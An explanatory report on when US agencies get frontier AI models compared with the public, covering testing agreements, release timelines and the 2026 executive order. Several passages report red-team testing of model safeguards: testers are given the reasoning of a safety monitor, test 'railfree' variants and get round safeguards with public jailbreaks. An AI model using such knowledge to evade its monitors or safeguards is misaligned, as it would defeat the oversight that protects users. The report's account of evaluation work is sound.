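# Do Governments Get Frontier AI Before the Public or After It?

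## What does it mean for a government to have a model first?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and sell access to individuals, firms and public bodies. Governments therefore buy access much as any large organisation might. They also worry that a strong new model could help hackers or weapons-makers, and the American and British governments now examine some models before their release.

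People who look at government testing conclude that governments see the strongest AI before anyone else, while people who look at office software conclude that civil servants work with models the public has already moved past. Both can be right, because specialists test unreleased models for skills such as breaking into networks, while caseworkers draft letters with approved ones.

### The dates in a model's life

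A new model becomes available in stages. The company's own staff can use it once training finishes, and then outside testers get access. Selected customers often get a limited preview before general availability, the date from which any ordinary customer can use the model. The model usually reaches a government cloud later. This is a separate part of a commercial cloud, such as Microsoft's Azure Government or Amazon's AWS GovCloud, that meets US government security rules and also serves some regulated firms. A few models go on to a classified network.

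Companies seldom publish the date a model finished training, and that date is imprecise anyway because developers keep adjusting the model and its safeguards while outsiders test them. Whatever the exact date, the developer always has the model before any government does, so "the government had it first" can only mean first among outsiders.

A claim that a government had a model first is incomplete unless it says which later date the government's access is being compared with. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the executive order on advanced AI security that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That period ends when the limited preview starts, not at general availability, so the government's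 head start over the public could be much longer than 30 days.

### Testing a model, using it, and holding a copy

Evaluation access lets officials test a model, often before release, but not use it for government work. Operational access lets an agency use a model in its own work. The two have little to do with each other in practice, and most confusion about whether governments or the public get models first comes from treating one as evidence of the other.

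The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for evaluation in 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the release, reports that the institute tested the model on expert-level hacking puzzles and simulated attacks on corporate networks. Its testers also attacked the safeguards, and to help them OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the automated monitor that screens the model's answers and the exact wording of the policy it applies, neither of which customers see. The arrangement did not allow civil servants to use GPT-5.6 for ordinary government work, such as summarising planning applications.

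Testers may not have the same product that the public later gets. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, covers both a "launch candidate" and a "railfree" variant, which, as the name suggests, lacked some of the usual guard rails. An official with that kind of access learns what a model can do with fewer restrictions. This gives the official information the public lacks, but it doesn't help an agency clear a backlog of benefit claims.

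It also matters where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help and can alter it. Almost everyone else uses a frontier model through a company's servers. The company can log the traffic, block some requests and switch the model off entirely, but it cannot switch off a copy on a customer's own hardware. In June 2026, after the US government issued an export-control order, Anthropic abruptly disabled its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users, according to a Reuters report that TechCentral carried.

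Governments, too, normally access models through servers, even when they use products with "government" in the name. OpenAI says in its help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* that it owns and manages the version of ChatGPT for federal agencies. Agencies install an older product, ChatGPT Gov, in their own Microsoft cloud environment, but they host only the interface where staff type, not the model. OpenAI guards GPT-5.6's weights with access controls, monitoring and limits on what data can leave its systems.

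### The security terms

Four terms recur in any account of how a public model becomes a government one.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) authorises cloud services for US federal use at Low, Moderate or High security. Moderate covers a good deal of sensitive but unclassified work. FedRAMP authorises the service and not each model inside it, so a company with an authorised service may be able to add a new model without starting again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, through which other software calls its models, had obtained Moderate authorisation.

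An authority to operate is an agency's formal decision that a system may run with its data. FedRAMP supplies much of the evidence, but each agency makes its own decision, and two agencies can decide differently about the same product. This is one reason a model can be available to the federal government weeks or months before staff at a given department can use it.

Impact Levels are the US military's scale for cloud security. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers data up to Secret. A model that a civilian agency uses at FedRAMP Moderate may therefore be off limits to a soldier whose data requires level 5.

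An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, so software on it cannot call a company's public servers. A copy of the model's weights has to go onto the network, by physical or other special transfer, and run there. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) reported on 15 January that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had arrived in the clouds Microsoft provides for classified work. That copy is still in a vendor's cloud, so the agency using it does not own the model and cannot do whatever it likes with it.

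### Lead, lag and two other measures

Two subtractions turn these dates into something one can compare across models:

pre-release lead = date of general availability − date of the government's first access

accreditation lag = date of availability in an environment approved for government data − date of general availability

A government's lead is how long officials have a model before the public does, and its lag is how long agencies wait after the public release for a version they can use with government data. A single model can have both, and usually has several lags, one for each approved environment.

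Days are a crude unit, however, when companies release models at an uneven pace. A sixty-day lag might mean that nothing newer exists, or that two better models have come out since. An alternative is to count releases behind, which is the number of newer models from the same developer that the public can already use. This avoids the problem of uneven timing but treats every release as an equal step, even though some are tiny.

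Benchmark points behind is the gap in score, on the same test, between the best public model and the best one that government staff may use. The gap depends heavily on the test, though it looks like the most direct measure of a delay's effect. An agency that still had GPT-5.5 after the public moved to GPT-5.6 Sol would be 3, 10 or 50 points behind on three different tests of hacking alone. On UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, according to OpenAI's system card, Sol scored 95.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, with margins of error of roughly ten points on each. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Sol finished in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, though ten attempts per model is a small sample. Irregular, a private security lab, ran its own long attack scenarios and found that Sol's average success rate was 28%, about three points better than GPT-5.5's. Any figure of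 this kind needs to be reported with the name of its test.

### GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a balanced model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. It is a good example because companies and reporters published dates for nearly every stage of its release.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI had been previewing the model with the US government for a month, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. That day, about 20 companies got the model in a preview that OpenAI kept small at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July. Counting from late May, the government's lead over the public was about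 six weeks.

That figure may overstate the government's lead, because officials may have been shown the model before they could run it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government, which could describe a slide presentation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports weeks of government testing, so some officials probably did run it. But the cyber chapter of the system card lists outside evaluations only by Irregular and UK AISI, whereas the contents of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card also list one by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of UK AISI. If American hands-on testing began only with the preview, the lead in evaluation access shrinks to 13 days. The public record shows only that the lead was somewhere between 13 days and the earlier figure.

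Four private companies that specialise in attacking models' safeguards had access from 3 June, 36 days before the public. So for part of June, these contractors may have been using a model that most American officials knew only from briefings.

On 9 July the order reversed. Microsoft put the whole family on sale in its ordinary commercial cloud that day, when the models became generally available (Microsoft, 2026). Its government customers waited 62 days, until 9 September, when *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (Microsoft, 2026) announced Sol, Terra and Luna in Azure Government. Because Microsoft sold both versions, the lag does not reflect a difference between vendors.

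Amazon was quicker, at 46 days, but offered less. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), dated 24 August, covers the two smaller models but not Sol. AWS describes Terra as giving GPT-5.5-level performance at half the cost. Its government customers got roughly the abilities of OpenAI's previous model for less money, without the improvement that had made officials nervous in June.

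A much shorter lag is also defensible. In Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that federal customers got GPT-5.6 one day after the public, through the FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT Enterprise. Agencies that had bought that version under OneGov, a federal discount scheme, could use the new models there. An unnamed source told the same outlet that all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services had several of the models in late July. The one-day figure comes from the vendor and describes when an agency could have had the model, while the late-July date rests on one source but describes access that staff actually had.

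| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from public release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI begins previewing GPT-5.6 with US officials | about −44 | Axios |
| 3 June | Four private testing companies get access | −36 | OpenAI |
| 26 June | Limited preview for about 20 companies | −13 | Axios |
| 9 July | General availability | 0 | Axios |
| 10 July | ChatGPT Enterprise at FedRAMP Moderate, by the company's account | +1 | Nextgov/FCW |
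| Late July | Staff at Health and Human Services | +12 to +22 | Nextgov/FCW |
| 24 August | Terra and Luna in AWS GovCloud | +46 | AWS |
| 9 September | Sol, Terra and Luna in Azure Government | +62 | Microsoft |

All four lags are real, and each applies to a different group of users. An agency that wanted only a chat assistant for unclassified work could have had Sol almost immediately. An agency that had built its own software inside Azure Government had to wait two months, regardless of what ChatGPT Enterprise offered. The faster option also had fewer features. OpenAI's help page lists only the ordinary chat mode for the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT on the web, with a search tool that uses stored copies of web pages instead of live ones.

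The same government was thus both ahead of the public and behind it within one summer. In June its officials were learning what Sol could do while nearly every American company had no access to it. In August a federal developer on AWS GovCloud was still waiting for Sol, although any paying customer could use it. The full GPT-5.6 family reached Azure Government six days after OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, began rolling out on 3 September. *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026) announced the new model that day for Microsoft's commercial cloud, starting with customers in a limited access programme. Whether Azure Government was one release behind the public or level with it on the day it got GPT-5.6 depends on whether a staged rollout counts as a release.

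A model's name also doesn't always identify its version. In August OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna under the same names, while the July versions stayed in use in some of its products. OpenAI's safety documents distinguish the versions by month, but Microsoft's September announcement gives only the names. If Azure Government received the July Sol, its users were a version behind, which a count of releases would miss. If it received the August Sol, the 62 days overstate the wait, because that version did not exist on 9 July.

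## Which US officials see a model before it is released?

Two sets of American officials can see a frontier model before its release. One is a small testing office in the Commerce Department, which has had agreements with AI companies since August 2024. The other is a group of security agencies, most importantly the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic-intelligence service, which gained a formal role under the executive order of June 2026. When the government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, the testing office had little influence on the decisions, and people close to the president had much more.

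### The first agreements and the first tests

The testing office is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

Companies give the office access voluntarily. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not set a minimum number of days of access before release.

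The institute's first published pre-release test covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released on 22 October 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American and British institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but the findings did not become public until 19 November, four weeks after it.

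According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in their own set-up that might have held the model back. They fixed what they found, ran the full tests, and wrote up the results. In many tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task, ran whatever command it proposed on an isolated computer, returned the output, and repeated this until the model succeeded or ran out of attempts.

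The new Sonnet did about as well as models already available to the public. On Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, it solved 13, against 14 for the best older model. It solved 36% of the British institute's tasks for a "cybersecurity apprentice", against 29% for the best older model. Its largest gain in the American institute's tests was in improving other machine-learning models, where it averaged 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% for the best older model. In biology it did much worse than human experts on most multiple-choice questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave it software tools. Both institutes could routinely get round its safeguards, and the American institute did so with jailbreaks (inputs written to defeat safeguards) that were already public.

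The same two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. They counted a hacking task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). By that measure, o1 solved 45% of the 40 Cybench tasks, while the best older model solved 35%. With so few tasks, the standard error on each score is about eight percentage points, so the ten-point gap is suggestive at most. On the British institute's tasks, o1 tied with the best older model at apprentice level and did worse at the easier "technical non-expert" level, scoring 79% against 90%.

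The officials who saw these two models early learned that the next public model would be roughly as good at hacking as the current ones. That was useful to know but gave them little advantage over anyone. The tests may have missed some of the models' abilities, because the testers spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. A user with more money and patience could probably have got more out of either model.

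The institutes also disclaimed any role in approving the models. In both reports, they warn readers not to take the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate for release. In 2024, early access gave officials information and a chance to advise the developer, but the company still decided whether to release the model.

### What testers get, and for how long

The o1 that officials tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version. By 2026, developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026. If a model refuses to write an attack on a computer network, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. The government wants to measure that underlying ability because someone who later finds a way past the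 refusals could use it.

An early version can also be less capable than the final one. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They warned that a version better tuned for tools might score higher on many of the tests. An official with pre-release access may therefore see a model that has fewer restrictions than the public version but is less capable in some respects.

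No one has published how many days the testers had with either model. Both reports call it a "limited period". For o1, staff had time to run the full set of tests, find remaining problems, and run the full set again. One line in the Sonnet report dates the tested version to 10 October 2024, twelve days before the public release. But the line calls 10 October the release date, which contradicts the rest of the report, so it may be a mistake.

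Both reports describe the testing time as too short. They say that ordinary users would probably discover techniques the testers had not, and that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions. This makes early access less useful, because a few specialists with a few weeks can easily know less about a model than the public collectively knows a month after its release.

Early on, experts from the NSA and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, read transcripts of o1's attempts at the hacking tasks and assessed how realistic the tasks were. This access was narrow because an analyst reading a transcript cannot put new questions to the model. The 2026 agreements go further. They support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. A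 group called the TRAINS Taskforce collects feedback from the agencies. NIST's announcement does not specify whether classified testing puts a copy of a model's weights on government machines or only connects those machines to a company's servers.

### More than 40 evaluations

The announcement of 5 May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major labs now give CAISI early access. Whether these five include every frontier developer depends on the definition. Meta was not part of the announcement, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* includes it among the companies developing frontier models.

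NIST said that by May 2026 CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The number is good evidence that testing had become routine. It works out to about two a month if the count begins with the agreements of August 2024.

The total of 40 evaluations could include testing before release, assessment after release and "other research", since the preceding sentence in the announcement mentions all three. NIST gave no list, so several evaluations might concern one model. The total therefore doesn't establish that officials saw 40 models before the public did. CAISI has certainly evaluated some models that were already public. A June 2026 letter to the administration, published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), cites its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The total also doesn't show how long each test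 lasted or whether any developer changed its model as a result.

CAISI is small for this much work. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, told a House hearing in July that the office could use more resources and struggles to recruit testers who would earn far more in the private sector. A bill to make the office permanent in law would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the office needed closer to $100 million.

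The government has not given a clear figure for CAISI's staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that UK AISI had more than three times as many people. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the director's job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

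### Why the security agencies came in

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and offered it only to selected partners through a program called Project Glasswing. The announcement alarmed officials because people can use this ability to break into systems as well as to repair them. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending the country's power grids and water systems, still had no access to Mythos, even though Anthropic's agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been in place for more than a year and a half.

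The government's security case rests largely on this episode. The argument is that if a new model can find thousands of flaws, defenders need time to find and repair them before attackers get the same model. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who blames Anthropic for spreading panic, accepts part of this argument. He complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", but allowed that there was "some truth to it", as quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet issued with the June order, put the defence of military and civilian government networks first among the order's aims.

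According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final text a scaled-back version.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns the government's own defences. Section 3, on access to unreleased models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a multi-step process.

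First, the agencies must develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Only cyber ability counts, so the order would not cover a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking, although CAISI also tests for biological risks.

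Second, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. The order sets no time limit for this stage. Officials presumably need some access to the model to answer, so they could have worked with it for a while before the 30-day period begins.

Third, once a model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The framework is voluntary, so the developer could also give no access. News reports often misdescribe the 30 days as running up to public release. Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how officials may use the model.

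Fourth, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so officials get a say in which companies receive a model early, as well as an early look of their own.

The section ends with the limit that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or approval before a model is released. The order also has no provision for what happens if the tests go badly. The NSA's director can decide that a model is a covered frontier model, but the order gives no one the power to delay its release.

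The order shifts responsibility away from CAISI, which it does not mention by name. The lead agencies must consult several bodies when setting up the process, including the Commerce Department through NIST, but the NSA's director does not have to consult the department about a particular model. Civilian scientists who had tested frontier models for almost two years thus had no guaranteed part in the most important judgement. The choice is reasonable to defend, since the NSA knows more about real cyber operations than a standards agency does, and a secret benchmark is harder for a company to train its model on. Secrecy also makes the results harder for anyone outside to check. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the secret benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose risk categories are public.

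The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, says the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the threshold were too narrow, or 30 days were too short to find the risk. It also says that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target. The order provides no new funding.

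### The summer of 2026

The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within two weeks of signing an order that ruled out mandatory approval. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), and Anthropic had unveiled both only days earlier.

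Transformer reports that Commerce formally made the decision to issue the directive, but that the decision was really the outcome of a contest for influence among people with access to the president. It also reports that CAISI, which is part of Commerce, had only a peripheral role. The order's review process did not yet exist, and the agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and the framework.

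The legal basis was uncertain. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Applying this theory to a chatbot is doubtful, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, because under the department's own guidance, potential access to outputs that do not yet exist is not a release of technology. The department might instead have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights in May 2025.

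Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also disputed the facts, telling reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. This was one expert's summary of his colleagues' views, and he had seen research on Fable but not any classified material officials may have had. Still, the way the government ended the restriction is hard to explain if its concern was a dangerous model. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, the more powerful of the two, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Officials may have worried more about who had access than about the model's strength, since a few vetted defenders with Mythos may be less of a risk than millions of unknown users with Fable.

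OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same day to about 20 customers approved by the administration, 13 days before the public got it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. In its formal statement OpenAI was milder, and said only that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". The company also argued that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own danger threshold. But it accepted that Sol might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools, and gave that as a reason for releasing it in phases. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

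Altman's account is the best evidence that officials influenced the timing of a release, because he had no obvious reason to invent a request that embarrassed the government he was working with. The delay he describes was short. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI was free to refuse. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that it wasn't, because the company had seen the government take a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier, so the request worked as a threat. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar complaint, calling the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Agreement between political opponents makes this reading more plausible, but both infer pressure from the order of events. No public document shows that the administration threatened OpenAI.

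The government may also have lacked the legal authority to stop OpenAI for long. Just Security notes that a compulsory permit system would need a basis in an existing statute or a new law, and that courts would quickly block one without it. But a company could win such a case and still be worse off if its competitors sold newer models during months of litigation.

Democrats in Congress objected to both the secrecy of the process and its effects. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access", without any law, process or oversight. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Until the general release, firms on the approved-customer list could also use a stronger model than their competitors, and OpenAI did not name those firms.

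In July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House was now dictating which companies and organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), summarising the story on 18 July in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, but a company might be free to stay out of the programme and still have no final say over its partner list once it joined. The anonymous sources might equally have described consultation as control. The order provides for the government and developers to choose partners together, and the disagreement is over how much weight the developer's view carries.

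### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework in early August, roughly on time. An official confirmed this on 3 August and mentioned a meeting with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, so the two count as one opinion on whether the framework amounts to licensing.

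There is a case for keeping the threshold and the tests secret. If developers knew the exact threshold, one could train a model to score just under it, and publishing the tests would show attackers which skills the NSA considers most dangerous. These reasons don't justify withholding the number of days, the list of agencies with access or the rules for choosing partners, which would tell an attacker nothing useful. Without that information, outsiders can't work out how far ahead of the public American officials now are, even for models whose release dates are known.

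CAISI has also released less information. Budd's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". Transformer reported that CAISI stopped publishing reports in June. The halt may not have been complete at first, because NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model released on 16 June. By November, the office had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News.

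### Knowledge, influence or capability?

Officials with pre-release access to a model might learn what it can do, influence its release, or use it for the government's own purposes.

Knowledge is the best-documented benefit of early access. CAISI's agreements exist to provide it, and the 2024 reports describe in detail what officials learned. The value of that knowledge depends on how different the new model is from public ones. It was slight for Sonnet and o1, but probably much larger for a model like Mythos, which the government, judging by its reaction, seems not to have anticipated. Knowing about a threat is also useful only to officials who can act on it. If a CAISI analyst learned in March that a model could break into hospital networks, CISA or the hospitals would still need to act before the model came out.

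The government's influence over frontier models in June and July 2026 is well documented, and it did not depend on testing. Commerce restricted Fable 5 after Anthropic had released it, so the government did not need early access to act. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when the government asked. No one has published test results that explain either decision. Officials with no access to the models could have made the same requests, as long as they had the president's backing.

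The argument that testing also gives the government a capability is more speculative but worth taking seriously. Testers can receive versions without safeguards, which almost no customer gets, and can use them in classified settings alongside colleagues from other agencies. Suppose an NSA evaluator asks such a model to find flaws in a widely used program, and it finds one that nobody knew about. The evaluator can now use that discovery, even if the official purpose was only to test the model, so testing a model's hacking is harder to separate from using it than testing its letter writing.

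Several facts suggest that officials do not use early access for intelligence or military work. The published tests relied heavily on competition puzzles, whose answers are of no use to a spy. The order sets conditions on how officials may use a model, although the framework that would spell them out is secret. CAISI's staff and budget are too small, and its periods of access too short, to support sustained operations. No public source describes officials using a test copy for intelligence or military work. This is weak evidence about the NSA, which would keep such use secret, but stronger evidence about CAISI, whose work was fairly open until the middle of 2026.

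The order provides for use of the models separately from pre-release testing. It directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Three days later, a presidential memorandum directed the national-security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those instructions would have been largely unnecessary if the pre-release tests let officials use the models in their work.

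The officials who test models have since started to become less separate from those who decide on releases. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News published on 8 November. The new reporting arrangement could mean that test results reach the people who decide on releases sooner, which was not happening in June. It also makes CAISSI's findings harder to trust as independent, because its testers would be answering to the officials whose decisions those findings might contradict.

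## Do US agencies use models that the public cannot?

At least one US agency has used a frontier model that the public could not. In April 2026 the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. Dozens of other organisations, including private companies, also had access, but CISA did not get it until June. Companies have also adapted some models specifically for the government. These can run on networks that the public versions can't, and at least one refuses fewer requests, but nobody has shown that they are more capable in general.

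### Who had Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic chose the first outside users of Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April and offered it through Project Glasswing to organisations that wanted to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Before the launch, it had briefed senior officials across the government, including staff at CISA and CAISI, on the model's uses in attack and defence, according to *White House Works To Give US Agencies Access To Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on launch day that a company official would not say whether the Pentagon had also been briefed. Agencies got access to the model at very different times.

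The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos within twelve days, according to two sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One of them said it was also in use elsewhere in the Defense Department. Anthropic had named only 12 of its roughly 40 partners, and one source said the NSA was among the others. Reuters could not immediately verify the claim in its story, published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). Reports in June that NSA analysts had lost access to a later version of the model make the April claim much more credible.

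CISA did not have access to Mythos on 21 April, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CAISI was reportedly testing the model by then, and the Treasury was still negotiating for it. Anthropic's partners already included financial firms, so some companies that the Treasury worries about had the model before the Treasury did. The NSA's British counterparts also had access, through UK AISI. Nobody has fully explained CISA's delay. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce under the second Trump administration, but Axios could not establish whether that contributed.

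The White House wanted to spread the model more widely. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the two sides were discussing how to deploy it across the government. Two days earlier Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, had emailed officials at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, among others, to say that his office was setting up protections before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He didn't promise access or a date. The word "modified" suggests that civilian agencies might have received a more restricted model than the private partners were using, although he didn't describe the changes.

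Eight weeks later, agency technology chiefs were still waiting for clear directions, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview at about that time, but it too lacked White House guidance, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. CISA had waited about nine weeks, and Anthropic unveiled the next version, Mythos 5, within days of CISA getting access, so the country's main civilian cyber defender was one release behind almost immediately.

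CISA was using the model in its operations rather than evaluating it. An anonymous source told CPO Magazine that a CISA team that normally runs security assessments and practice attacks for other agencies was scanning the government's own software with the model and had already found a "large number" of flaws.

Private users were doing the same work on a larger scale. Glasswing grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Some of them reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. The organisations did the counting themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the owners had fixed. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, says that one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems,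 with code in 138 repositories, in 12 days. By its own estimate, a review of that size used to take a bigger team several months, which gives some idea of what agencies without the model were missing.

### The NSA loses Mythos 5

The government's own export controls disrupted the privileged access of the NSA, the agency best placed to use Mythos 5. After the controls led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), which relied on two people familiar with the matter. One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

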